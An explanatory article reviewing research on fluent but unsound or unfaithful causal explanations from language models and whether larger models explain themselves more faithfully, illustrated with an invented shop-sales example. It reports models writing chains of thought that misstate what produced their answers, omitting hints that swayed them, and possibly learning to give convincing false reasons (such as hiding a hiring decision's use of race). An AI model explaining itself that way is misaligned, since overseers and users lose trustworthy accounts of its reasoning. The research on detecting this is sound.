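# Fluent but Unsound Causal Explanations in Language Models, and the Effect of Model Size

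## What makes an explanation readable, correct, supported and faithful

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People use them to look things up and to explain things, such as why a fever came back or why a bridge cracked. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes a doctor who types in a clinical question and gets back a paragraph that could pass for a senior colleague's.

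A language model's bad explanations can read as well as its good ones. The model may name a cause that had nothing to do with the effect, or reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Researchers want to know how often this happens and whether larger models do it less. Both questions require separate terms for the ways an explanation can succeed or fail, because those ways are largely independent.

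### How a model produces an explanation

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could follow, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Chaturvedi and colleagues write the probability of token number $t$, given all the tokens before it, as $P(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1})$. Multiplying these probabilities for every token in a passage gives the probability of the passage.

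After "Sales rose in December because of the new", a language model may give "lighting" a high probability because the question mentioned lighting and similar sentences often end that way. The procedure has no separate step that checks whether lighting raised sales. Training can still build a great deal of knowledge into the probabilities, but nothing guarantees that they reflect it in a given case. Chaturvedi and colleagues contrast this with a database, which returns nothing when it has no matching record. A language model still returns text, although the text may say that it has no answer.

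The probabilities come from a neural network, which consists of connected layers of simple calculating units. Each connection has a strength, and during training an algorithm adjusts these strengths whenever the network makes mistakes, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains. The adjustable numbers are the model's parameters, and model size is the number of parameters. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) points out that each parameter must be stored in the computer's memory. It gives the example of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 in four sizes, from 124 million parameters (124M) to 1.5 billion (1.5B).

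"Small" has no fixed meaning for language models. *A Survey on Collaborative Mechanisms Between Large and Small Language Models* (2025) uses it for models with millions to a few hundred million parameters. Zhao and Yan (2026), in *Generating Effective CoT Traces for Mitigating Causal Hallucination*, set the limit at 1.5B. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) sets it at about 4B, because a model of that size fits into 8 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. *The Rise of Small Language Models in Healthcare* (2025) goes up to 7B, roughly what a local machine can run without a high-end graphics processor, and the small models of Advani (2026), in *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, have 7B to 9B. Because a 7B model is small by some of these definitions and far above the limit in others, a finding about "small models" means little without their parameter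 counts.

Small and large models share the same general design, but small models have fewer and narrower layers. Developers also tend to train small models on smaller, more selective datasets, and often make them by distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Comparing a 1B model with a 70B model therefore rarely isolates the effect of size.

Pre-training on a huge body of text produces a general-purpose base model. Fine-tuning then trains that model further on a narrower set of examples, such as medical questions with worked answers. Many research methods add their own prompts or training to a model that somebody else built, called the method's backbone. The distinction between a method and its backbone matters when results disagree. Zhao and Yan, for instance, took existing methods for finding causes in text and reran them with a 1.5B model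 in place of the original ones. A score from such a test depends on both the method and the backbone, so it may not hold with a different backbone.

A chain of thought is the step-by-step text that a model writes before or with its answer. When the steps come first, they are part of the input from which the model computes its answer, so they can influence it. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, distinguish chain of thought from post-hoc explanation, in which the model answers first and then justifies its answer. A post-hoc explanation cannot have produced the answer, even if it fits the answer well.

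### Four properties and one shop

Fluency is how readable, grammatical and well organised a text is, regardless of whether it is true. Researchers more often measure plausibility, which is broader. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) defines it as how convincing an explanation appears or how well it fits human reasoning. Plausibility depends on the reader. Technical vocabulary in a diagnosis may convince a layperson while a doctor notices the bad reasoning, yet both could still agree that the diagnosis is well written.

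An answer is correct if its final verdict matches the truth, regardless of the sentences around it.

Soundness is a term from logic. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness*, an argument is valid if its premises cannot be true while its conclusion is false, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. For example, "All toasters are gold, and all gold things travel through time, so all toasters travel through time" is valid but unsound, because its premises are false. Few causal explanations can meet this standard, because few are deductive arguments, whose premises guarantee the conclusion. Most are inductive, which means that the premises give only some grounds for the conclusion, according to Stanford University's *Validity and Invalidity, Soundness and Unsoundness*. For a causal explanation, soundness therefore has to mean something looser,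 that the premises are true and give good grounds for believing the conclusion.

An explanation is faithful if it names the factors that actually produced the model's answer, whether or not it is correct about the world. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats faithfulness as separate from what makes an explanation persuasive or useful to people. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) warns that some writers on hallucination use the word differently, calling an output faithful when it sticks to the user's input. A summary can be faithful in that sense and reveal nothing about how the model arrived at it.

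A good explanation may need more than these four properties. Mahon, Ford and Hackett (2026) argue in *A Definition of Good Explanations and the Challenges Explaining LLM Outputs* that it also depends on what the listener already believes. But the four are already easy to confuse, and an invented example helps to tell them apart.

Suppose a shop fits new lights at the end of November and sells 20 per cent more in December than in November. The owner gives a model the sales sheet and asks whether the lights caused the increase. The sheet also covers the two previous years, when the shop had its old lights, and sales rose by the same 20 per cent from November to December in both. Suppose also that the lights had no effect and Christmas caused the whole increase. Below are five explanations a model might write, each with an assumption about what actually produced the model's answer.

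| | Explanation | What produced the answer | Fluent | Correct | Sound | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Yes. The new lighting made the shop more inviting, and customers who feel at ease stay longer and buy more." | The order of events: lights first, sales after | Yes | No | No | No |
| B | "Yes. Sales went up right after the lights went in, so the lights must be the reason." | The order of events | Yes | No | No | Yes |
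| C | "No. Lighting never affects what customers buy, so the rise must come from Christmas." | The word "December" in the question | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| D | "No. Sales rose just as much in the last two Decembers, under the old lights. Christmas explains it." | The word "December" in the question | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| E | "no. dec +20 last yr, yr before also, lights old then. so xmas" | The figures for earlier years | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

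A and B give the same wrong verdict for the same underlying reason. B is a very poor argument about the shop, but it accurately reports the model's reasoning. Herrewijnen and colleagues make the general point that an explanation can faithfully reflect the reasoning behind an incorrect prediction, and that a convincing explanation can misstate the reasoning behind a prediction.

C reaches a correct answer through flawed reasoning. Its premise is false (lighting sometimes does affect what people buy), but its verdict is right. In Advani's arithmetic example, a model calculates 15 per cent of 80 by multiplying 80 by 0.2 and gets 12. The multiplier should be 0.15, and 80 times 0.2 is 16, so the second error cancels the first. Anyone who marks only the final answer would give full credit. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cautions against the opposite mistake of rejecting a conclusion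 because the argument for it is bad.

The fault in D is harder to catch, because the owner can check every statement in it against the sales sheet and find nothing wrong. The fault would show only with a sheet where the earlier Decembers were flat, because the model would still answer "Christmas". E is correct, supported and faithful but less readable, and a reader in a hurry might well prefer A.

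Fluency doesn't help readers find a false premise either. *From Small to Large* (2026) shows two explanations for the same medical question. They are alike in length, form and confidence, but they disagree about one anatomical fact, which determines the answer.

The four properties are not fully independent. A sound deductive argument cannot have a false conclusion, so in mathematics a sound explanation is also correct. A reasonable inductive argument, however, can still reach a false conclusion. Explanation D would be just as reasonable in a year when Christmas trade was poor and the lights did bring people in, but its verdict would be wrong.

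### Hallucination

A hallucination is fluent output that is false or unsupported by the input, the sources or the world. Chaturvedi and colleagues add that a confident tone does not show that output is a hallucination. A model can hedge a well-supported claim and state an unsupported one confidently.

The meaning of "hallucination" has changed over time. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the term to research on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original text. Work on summaries then introduced the now standard distinction between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which add something that can't be verified from the source but may still be true. If the model writes that the shop's sales fell in December, it contradicts the sheet. If it writes that the shop took on two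 extra assistants that month, it adds something the sheet doesn't mention. The shop may have hired them, but the model had no grounds for the statement.

Whether a sentence counts as a hallucination depends on what it is checked against. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that is given a passage saying Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model answers that he is fictional and has no real address, which is true but is an error when checked against the passage. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines extrinsic hallucination relative to the model's training data. By this definition, a model whose data ends in September 2023 is out of date but not hallucinating if it names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics after the Paris Games of 2024. Two papers can therefore report hallucination rates that measure different things.

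Bad inference is also hard to classify. Chaturvedi and colleagues list logical inconsistency as a type of hallucination, while Advani counts made-up information and invalid inference as separate errors. Separating them is more useful for explanations, because an explanation made up entirely of true statements can still fail to support its conclusion.

### What a causal claim asserts

"The lights raised sales" is a stronger claim than "the lights went in and sales rose". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, many scientists and statisticians take the difference to be that if one thing causes another, changing the first in the right way would change the second. Here, that means December sales would have been lower if the owner had kept the old lights. The sales sheet can't show this because it only records what sales were with the new lights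 that December.

Philosophers have objected that this definition is circular, since to manipulate something is already to cause a change in it. That is a problem for anyone who hopes to define causation in non-causal terms, but much less of one if the idea is only used to spell out what someone making a causal claim is committed to.

The encyclopedia's standard example is a barometer. Low air pressure is a common cause of the needle's movement and the storm, so the needle predicts storms well, but turning it by hand won't make it rain. Christmas may also be a common cause in the shop example. If the owner fitted the lights for the season, Christmas led to both the refit and the crowd of customers.

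An experiment is the most direct way to support a causal claim. A chain with forty shops could toss a coin for each shop to decide whether it gets new lights. The coin toss is unrelated to the season or the neighbourhood, so these could explain a difference between the two groups only by chance. The intervention must also affect the outcome only through the supposed cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a drug that does nothing by itself, but giving it helps patients recover through the placebo effect. Similarly, if every shop with new lights hangs out a banner about them, the banner may bring people in rather than the lights.

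Most people with a question about their sales don't have forty shops. They can still rule out a particular common cause, as the owner rules out Christmas by looking at earlier Decembers, but others, such as a rival closing down, remain possible. They can also point to a known mechanism. For example, customers in a dim shop may put things back because they can't read the price labels. A mechanism makes a cause believable, but on its own it shows only that the lights could have raised sales, not that they did. It is also the easiest kind of support to imitate. The line in explanation A about customers who feel at ease is a mechanism of sorts, and a fluent writer, human or machine, can produce one for almost any pair of events.

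An unsupported causal claim states that one thing caused or explains another without enough evidence for the link. For example, the claim that new lights raised sales by 20 per cent may be unsupported even if a fact-checker confirms that the lights were installed and that sales rose by that much. The claim might still turn out to be right. Zhao and Yan use "causal hallucination" for a model's tendency to treat events as causally linked whether or not they are.

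Faithfulness is also a causal matter. Saying that a model answered "Christmas" because of the earlier years' figures means that other figures could have changed its answer. This is easy to test, since anyone with access to the model can change the figures in the sheet and ask again, but the result is sometimes hard to interpret.

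## How a model can write an explanation that does not match how it reached its answer

An engineer who explains why a bridge cracked usually inspects the bridge, works out a cause and then writes a report. A language model's training data contains the report but not the inspection or the reasoning. Pre-training adjusts the model to predict each next word of the report, and it does not favour one internal process over another if both predict the same words. The process might resemble the engineer's reasoning, or it might go straight from "bridge" and "crack" to the phrases about metal fatigue that often follow them.

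Explanations also have a form that is easy to learn. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, point out that a model learns that "because" often introduces an explanation, and what sort of explanation usually answers a scientific question. Similarly, many worked solutions in the training data proceed in steps, so a prompt such as "let's think step by step" leads the model to write in steps. This often improves the answer, but the step-by-step format alone is no evidence that the model made the inferences the text describes.

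A language model can write an explanation in the form of a causal inference whether or not it made that inference, so the explanation may not match how it reached its answer. Floridi and colleagues make the stronger claim that these models only appear to infer causes from effects. This doesn't follow from the training procedure alone, because a model that learns to predict text may develop internal processes that amount to inference, if those predict best. Some researchers believe that this happens.

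The same is true when a model explains its own answer. Its training data is full of people giving reasons for their decisions, so it naturally continues "I answered Christmas because" with a reason a person might give. It may therefore tell the shop owner about sales figures from earlier years when the word "December" had determined the answer. *Mind the Gap* (2025) tested models from 1B to 70B parameters on three classification tasks. The models' explanations largely agreed with human judgement, but a gap remained between their apparent and actual reasoning. Admoni, Amir and colleagues similarly report in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* that the features driving an answer often differ from the ones its explanation stresses.

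### Reasoning written after the answer is fixed

A chain of thought can influence the answer that follows it, but does not always do so. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) call reasoning post-hoc if the model writes it after the conclusion is already certain. By this definition, a chain of thought written before the answer can be as post-hoc as a justification written after it.

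In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked in three ways for the point at which a model's answer becomes fixed. They trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the model's final answer from its activations, the numbers passing through the network. They cut the chain of thought short at various points and made the model answer immediately. They also had a second language model, a monitor, read the chain so far and judge whether it had reached an answer.

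On MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions that mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the beginning, long before the monitor could predict the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe and the monitor improved along the chain. For DeepSeek-R1, a 671B model, the average difference was 0.417 on the exam questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS, a 120B model, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so even on the harder questions, the model may have written some of its reasoning after it had settled on an answer.

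A probe may detect an answer that the network represents but has not yet selected. The forced answers are stronger evidence because the model itself produces them. Ending the chain as soon as the probe predicted an answer with high confidence also reduced the number of tokens by up to 80 per cent on the exam questions, with similar accuracy, which suggests that most of that text contributed little to the answer.

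How much a model depends on its reasoning text also varies with its training. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of model on five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about common sense and analysis. Instruction-tuned models learn from example answers and human feedback. Reasoning models are trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes, and write long chains of thought before answering. Distilled reasoning models learn from the written output of a stronger reasoning model. The study recorded each model's answer before and after its chain of thought.

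Distilled models changed their answer in 65 per cent of cases, instruction-tuned models in 25 per cent and reasoning models in 24 per cent. The distilled models started out more uncertain and often corrected an initial mistake. Reasoning models seldom changed their answer, but when they did, they were more likely than instruction-tuned models to switch to the right one. The contrast also appeared among three 32B models, one of each kind, so size can't explain it. Lewis-Lim and colleagues suspect that it comes from training, because the distilled models learned from worked reasoning and had no later training on human preferences to push them towards reasoning that people like to read.

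An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the reasoning had no effect, because a model may consider alternatives and return to its first answer. Lewis-Lim and colleagues therefore also tracked the probability of the final answer after each reasoning step. This probability mostly stayed flat for instruction-tuned models, except on hard questions, but rose for distilled models, often sharply at the last step.

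They then added misleading hints to the questions, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and looked at the cases where the hint changed the answer. In a distilled 7B model, the chain of thought often built up confidence in the hinted answer without acknowledging the hint. In QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, confidence in the hinted answer started high and stayed high, even when the chain acknowledged the hint. A chain of thought can therefore influence an answer while misreporting where it came from, and one that acknowledges the hint may not have influenced the answer at all.

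*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) names the two properties. Reasoning is causally faithful if the answer depends on it, and an explanation is explanatorily faithful if it reflects how the model decided. "Faithful" on its own still means explanatorily faithful here. Much of the literature uses one word for both properties, which matters a great deal for the question of model size.

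### Reasoning text as working state

Why would text that doesn't describe the model's reasoning help the model at all? Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, answer that the text is working state, meaning the information that a process needs in order to continue. The only thing that carries over from computing one token to computing the next is the text so far. In their notation,

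$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus \mathcal{M}(S_k)$$

where $S_k$ is the text after $k$ steps, $\mathcal{M}$ is the model and $\oplus$ means "append". Each step can do only a limited amount of work. By writing down a result and reading it back, the model can spread a long calculation over many steps.

Levy and colleagues compare a model writing out its reasoning to solving a problem on a whiteboard when you lose your memory every ten seconds and can add only one word each time. You would write whatever you needed to carry on. You might do several sums in your head and note only the result, or use abbreviations that nobody else understands. A stranger reading the board could easily misunderstand how you solved the problem.

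Their mathematical example is the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each one comes from all the earlier ones by the rule

$$C_n = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} C_i\,C_{n-1-i}$$

so that 42 is 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1. A program that writes out the sequence needs 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14 to get to 42, but those numbers don't reveal the rule. Nor do they have to mean what they seem to mean. Another program could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 whenever it reads one back. Its text would run 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and it would work equally well.

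The argument shows that reasoning text can be incomplete, or can mean something different to the model than to a reader. Only experiments can show how often either happens. Lanham and colleagues had a language model reword the beginnings of chains of thought without seeing the question, and then had the original model continue from there. On almost all tasks, accuracy hardly changed, so the original 175B-parameter model probably wasn't encoding useful hidden information in its choice of words. The test can't show whether the text left something out. Levy and colleagues state that reasoning text is not a faithful explanation, but the studies they cite support only the weaker claim that it is not reliably faithful.

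### How researchers test faithfulness

Researchers have no independent record of a model's reasoning to compare with its explanation, so they change something and observe the effect on the output.

Lanham and colleagues tested whether a model's answer depends on its chain of thought by changing the chain. They cut chains short after each sentence and asked for an answer. This answer differed from the one given after the full chain less than 10 per cent of the time on three sets of school science questions, and more than 60 per cent of the time on a set of algebra problems. They also inserted mistakes. In one algebra problem, the correct step was to take 24 per cent of 30 per cent, giving 7.2 per cent. With "24" changed to "20", the model continued to 6 per cent, found no such option and chose 4.67 per cent, so it was clearly using the text. Replacing the whole chain with dots brought no gain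 in accuracy, which suggests that the chain's content matters and not only the extra computation that more tokens allow. All of these tests concern causal faithfulness, meaning whether the answer depends on the text, and they don't show whether the text gives the real reasons.

Another approach is to give a model a reason to choose a particular answer and check whether its explanation mentions that reason. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without hints and then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably caused the switch, so a faithful chain of thought should mention it. The share of switches in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models. It also varied by type of hint, and was 79.4 per cent when the hint was presented as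 coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5 per cent when the hint was that the model had given that answer before.

These percentages depend heavily on the judging method. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that 69.7 per cent of the chains acknowledged the hint. A keyword search, with a panel of three models judging the unclear cases, found that 82.6 per cent did. Qwen3.5-27B came seventh of the 12 models by one method and first by the other. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1, 74.8 per cent, is almost double the 39 per cent from an earlier experiment, which used less explicit hints and a narrower definition of acknowledgement.

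Someone who reads only the final answer would miss most of the admissions. By a rough keyword count, the reasoning text mentioned the hint about 87.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 28.6 per cent for the final answer text.

Tests that plant hints in prompts reveal only the failures researchers thought to test for. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) add in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that hints mislead models less often as the models become more capable, which leaves fewer cases to examine. They prefer to test whether an explanation helps a reader predict the model's other answers. If a model's explanation for a diagnosis is the patient's age, for example, a reader should be able to predict its diagnosis for a similar patient of a different age. An explanation that helps with such predictions contains information about the model, whichever factors influenced its answer.

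Such tests have weaknesses. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that removing a comma can change a model's output, and that the same model can answer the same question differently on different runs. A prediction may therefore fail because the model is erratic rather than because the explanation is misleading. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) cautions that tests of this kind show whether the output changes but do not recover the computations inside the model. In its experiments, stronger changes to the input made the cited factors look more necessary.

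### Whether larger models are more faithful

Lanham and colleagues were among the first to test whether a model's size affects how faithful its reasoning is, using models from 810M to 175B parameters. Running all their tests at every size would have taken too much computing, so they instead measured how often a model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought. They reasoned that if the answer rarely changes, the chain is probably post-hoc. The 13B model changed its answer more often than the 175B model on seven of eight tasks, and by this measure it was the most faithful model of any size on six. The researchers concluded that a smaller model may be the better choice when faithful reasoning matters.

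The shortcut can make a model look unfaithful even when its reasoning text matches how it reached its answers. On one set of easy science questions, the 175B model was right 96 per cent of the time both with and without a chain of thought, so the two sets of answers could differ on at most 8 per cent of the questions. With so few differences possible, the model was bound to look unfaithful on that set.

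*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) found that very weak models can look unfaithful for a different reason, which is that they often favour one answer letter. A model that always picks A gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought, so it also looks unfaithful. To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues shuffled the answer options, counted how often the model still chose the same letter, and divided the original score by that share. In the Pythia family, from 70M to 2.8B, the correction largely removed the apparent unfaithfulness of the smallest models. In the Llama 2 family, from 7B to 70B, larger models scored as less faithful with or without the correction, so answer bias does not explain why the largest models scored poorly.

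The corrected score closely follows accuracy, with an $R^2$ of 0.74 (a value of 1 would mean that accuracy predicts the score perfectly). An example shows why. Two models take a test with four options, and both ignore their chains of thought. One always picks A, and the other always picks the right answer. Each gives the same answer with and without a chain, so both have an original score of 1. After the options are shuffled, the first model still picks A every time, so its corrected score is 1 ÷ 1 = 1. For the second model, the right answer keeps its letter only a quarter of the time, so its corrected score is 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4. The score makes the accurate model look four times as unfaithful, although neither model used its reasoning. Bentham and colleagues themselves doubt that such a measure captures faithfulness.

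A different method does support the underlying observation about dependence. Boppana and colleagues also ran their probe on smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, using the exam questions. At the start of the chain, the probe generally predicted the final answer more accurately in larger models. Its accuracy there was near chance for the 1.5B model and similar across the 7B, 14B and 32B models. A large model has less need for written reasoning on questions it can answer from memory.

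Siegel and colleagues measured explanatory faithfulness in 75 models from 13 families, with 500M to 72B parameters. They inserted a random adjective or adverb into a question and checked whether the model's answer changed and whether its explanation mentioned the new word. One question described a man sweeping the ground while someone entered a building, and asked whether it followed that the man was outdoors. A 72B model at first gave almost all of its probability to the answer that the text left this open. When "greyish" was added before "building", the model gave a 93.8 per cent probability that he was outdoors. Its explanation mentioned the sweeping but not "greyish".

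An obvious score is the share of answer-changing words that the explanations mention. But a model could get full marks by repeating the whole question every time. Siegel and colleagues therefore compare two rates:

$$\text{TPR} = P(\text{mentioned} \mid \text{answer changed}), \qquad \text{FPR} = P(\text{mentioned} \mid \text{answer unchanged})$$

A faithful explanation should have a high rate of mentioning insertions that changed the answer and a low rate of mentioning those that did not. A model that repeats everything scores 1 on both rates, so its explanations do not show which insertions mattered. The correlation between mentions and changes captures this, but it favours brief explanations when few words matter, and in one dataset only 1.4 per cent of the insertions changed the 72B model's answer. The researchers therefore asked for explanations of five different lengths, plotted the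 two rates against each other and measured the area under the curve, which they call F-AUROC. A value of 0.5 means that mentions carry no information about what changed the answer, and 1 means that they identify it perfectly.

Within each family, larger models scored higher on F-AUROC, and all the faithfulness measures rose with accuracy on the task. Bentham and colleagues' corrected score, by contrast, falls as accuracy rises. Accuracy can't raise F-AUROC directly, because to score well a model has to mention the words that changed its answer more often than the words that didn't.

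Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, had models explain their classifications by editing the input. For example, a model classifies a film review as positive, makes the smallest edit that should turn its verdict negative, and then classifies the edited review. If the verdict flips, the edit counts as faithful. The check comes from *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024), which requires a separate session for the second classification. Across ten models from 1B to over 70B, the share of successful flips rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. Over the about six doublings between 1B and 70B, that would come to more than 70 points, so the trend can't continue for long before the share reaches 100 per cent.

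A flipped verdict is fairly weak evidence of self-knowledge. If the shop owner asks what would have made the model credit the lights, it could invent a sales sheet in which earlier Decembers were disastrous. The verdict would flip, but the owner would learn little about how the model weighs smaller differences. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found a trade-off of this kind. Left to themselves, models did not try to predict their own behaviour, and their edits changed the verdict trivially. Kalyvas and colleagues checked that the edited texts stayed close to the originals, so their larger models weren't simply rewriting everything. Still, a model that understands film reviews better will also be better at writing a clearly negative one, which may explain part of the gain with size.

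They also found that an explanation can look better while becoming less faithful. When they asked models to name the key evidence before editing, the edits became smaller and overlapped more with the passages that human readers had marked as important, but fewer of the edits flipped the verdict.

Mayne and colleagues used the prediction test on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They took 7,000 pairs of similar cases, mostly from real datasets on subjects such as heart disease and staff turnover. Other language models, acting as predictors, saw a model's answer to one case and guessed its answer to the other, both with and without its explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

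$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If predictors are right 80 per cent of the time without the explanation and 87 per cent with it, the score is 7 ÷ 20, or 35 per cent. The 18 models scored between 11 and 36.5 per cent. Random variation in the models' answers limits how high any explanation could score, but only partly accounts for these results. For one 32B model that scored 35.6 per cent, a predictor that always gave the model's most likely answer would have scored 77.8 per cent.

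Scores rose steadily with size in the Qwen 3 family, and there was an upward trend in the Gemma 3 family. Among the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 models there was no clear trend. Mayne and colleagues suggest that weak models explain themselves poorly, but that size stops mattering much past a modest level of capability. Their count of highly misleading explanations, the ones that led every predictor to a wrong guess, fits this:

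| Family | Smaller model | Highly misleading | Larger model | Highly misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 0.6B | 15.1% | 32B | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 | 1B | 12.9% | 27B | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 nano | 8.4% | GPT-5.2 | 7.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | Haiku | 8.8% | Opus | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 | Flash | 5.8% | Pro | 7.8% |

In one case GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It let the car continue and explained that, because the numbers were equal, it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved, again choosing the option that would kill the men.

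An explanation may help predict a model's behaviour even if it contains little self-knowledge. Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. For the Qwen 3 models, the score for predictive value fell only from 34.2 to 31.2 per cent. Across all five families, the models' own explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 points higher than the replacements. This consistent advantage suggests that the explanations do draw on something other models lack, but most of their predictive value came from reasons that another capable model could also have given.

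Model size was hardly related to how often models acknowledged hints. Young found an $R^2$ of only 0.07 between the acknowledgement rate and the number of active parameters (those a model uses for each token). Two 32B models differed by almost 25 percentage points. However, comparing models from different developers could hide an effect of size. The study's only two models from the research institute AI2 had acknowledgement rates of 56.9 per cent at 7B and 81 per cent at 32B, though they came from slightly different releases.

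Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, ask whether an explanation is sufficient, meaning that it contains enough information to account for the output. They prove that, unless an explanation fully determines the output, it can be sufficient for one range of inputs and insufficient for another. Their measure, SCSuff, lets the model choose the range. The model answers a question, explains its answer, then writes and answers other inputs that would fit the same explanation. The researchers compare these new outputs with the original one.

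Suppose a model says that the lights made no difference because sales rose just as much in earlier Decembers. It would then invent sales sheets for other shops where sales also rose just as much in earlier Decembers. If it credited the lights for some of those shops, something missing from its explanation must have affected its answers.

The explanations were generally insufficient, even though Nguyen and colleagues call this a favourable setting for the models. Sufficiency was only weakly related to model size, accuracy or uncertainty. An earlier abstract of the work, *Sufficiency is Relative*, described it as uncorrelated with all three. The result is compatible with Siegel and colleagues' findings, because a larger model may more often mention a word that changed its answer and still leave out other things that mattered.

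The studies therefore disagree less than they appear to. Larger models tend to depend less on their written reasoning when a question is easy for them, but that doesn't make the reasoning a less faithful account. Explanations from very small models, around 1B parameters and below, are poor guides to what those models will do. Explanations improve as models grow from there, but it is uncertain whether they keep improving. Siegel and colleagues and Kalyvas and colleagues found gains up to about 70B on short classification tasks, while Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend among the leading models of early 2026. None of these studies varied size while holding training fixed, and results from Young and from Lewis-Lim and colleagues suggest that training matters at least as much as size.

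The encouraging results also come from tasks where people would seldom object to a model's real reasons. Siegel and colleagues point out that on common-sense questions, an accurate model's real reasons are usually ones that people would find convincing. A model that learns to give convincing reasons will then often give the true ones. Where people would reject the real reason, such as an applicant's race in a hiring decision, the same training could teach the model to give a false one.

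## How often correct answers come with wrong reasons

Researchers test whether an explanation is faithful by comparing it with the model's behaviour, but they have to compare it with the facts to test whether it is sound. They therefore need tasks where they know the right reason as well as the right answer. Software faults are useful because a programmer usually has to find the cause of a fault before repairing it.

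### Right verdict, wrong fault

In *Beyond True or False*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked ten models whether pieces of code contained a security fault and, if so, what caused it. One of their examples is a function that copies text with `strncpy` and then writes a result with `sprintf`. The `strncpy` call reads past the end of the memory it is meant to read, which attackers can sometimes exploit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly reported that the function was vulnerable, but it blamed `sprintf` for writing without checking how much room there is, and it described the faulty use of `strncpy` as "good practice". A developer who trusted this report would probably rewrite the `sprintf` line and leave the real fault in place.

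The main test used 114 faults from real software, each in its original and repaired versions, for a total of 228 samples. Security experts had checked the cause of every fault. Each model saw every sample twice, once as code alone and once with a note naming the type of fault to look for. GPT-5 then compared the cause each model gave with the known cause. It could accept different wording, but it had to reject a cause that pointed to the wrong function or variable, left out an essential link or was too general to be informative about the code.

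Of the models' 2,394 correct verdicts, 725 (30.3 per cent) came with the wrong cause. The share was 34.6 per cent when the models were given only the code and 26.1 per cent when they were also given the type of fault. Grok-4, one of the strongest models in the test, got the cause wrong in 39 of its 128 correct verdicts from code alone.

Lu and colleagues also rescored the models with a rule that takes their reasons into account. On a vulnerable sample, a model gets credit only if it flags the code and names the right cause. Flagging the code for the wrong cause counts as missing the fault. The rule is more lenient with repaired samples. Calling one safe counts as correct whatever the explanation, and flagging one counts as a false alarm unless the explanation shows an understanding of the repair or raises a different concern.

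Recall, the share of vulnerable samples that a model catches, falls sharply when the model must also name the right cause. Given only the code, Llama 3.1 8B had a recall of over 80 per cent on its verdicts, but under 10 per cent when the cause counted too. More than seven in eight of its correct alarms therefore named the wrong cause. A model can reach high recall by flagging nearly every sample as vulnerable.

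Mistakes by the judge, GPT-5, explain little of the overall figure. When researchers checked 400 of its decisions by hand, they found errors in 9 per cent of its rejections and 1.5 per cent of its acceptances. If the same rates hold among the correct verdicts, about 685 of them (28.6 per cent) give a wrong cause, rather than 725. GPT-5's task was fairly easy here because it had a known cause to compare with. It is much worse at noticing bad reasoning in general. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026), it gave full marks to 48.4 per cent of a set of solutions that paired an apparently valid answer with invalid reasoning.

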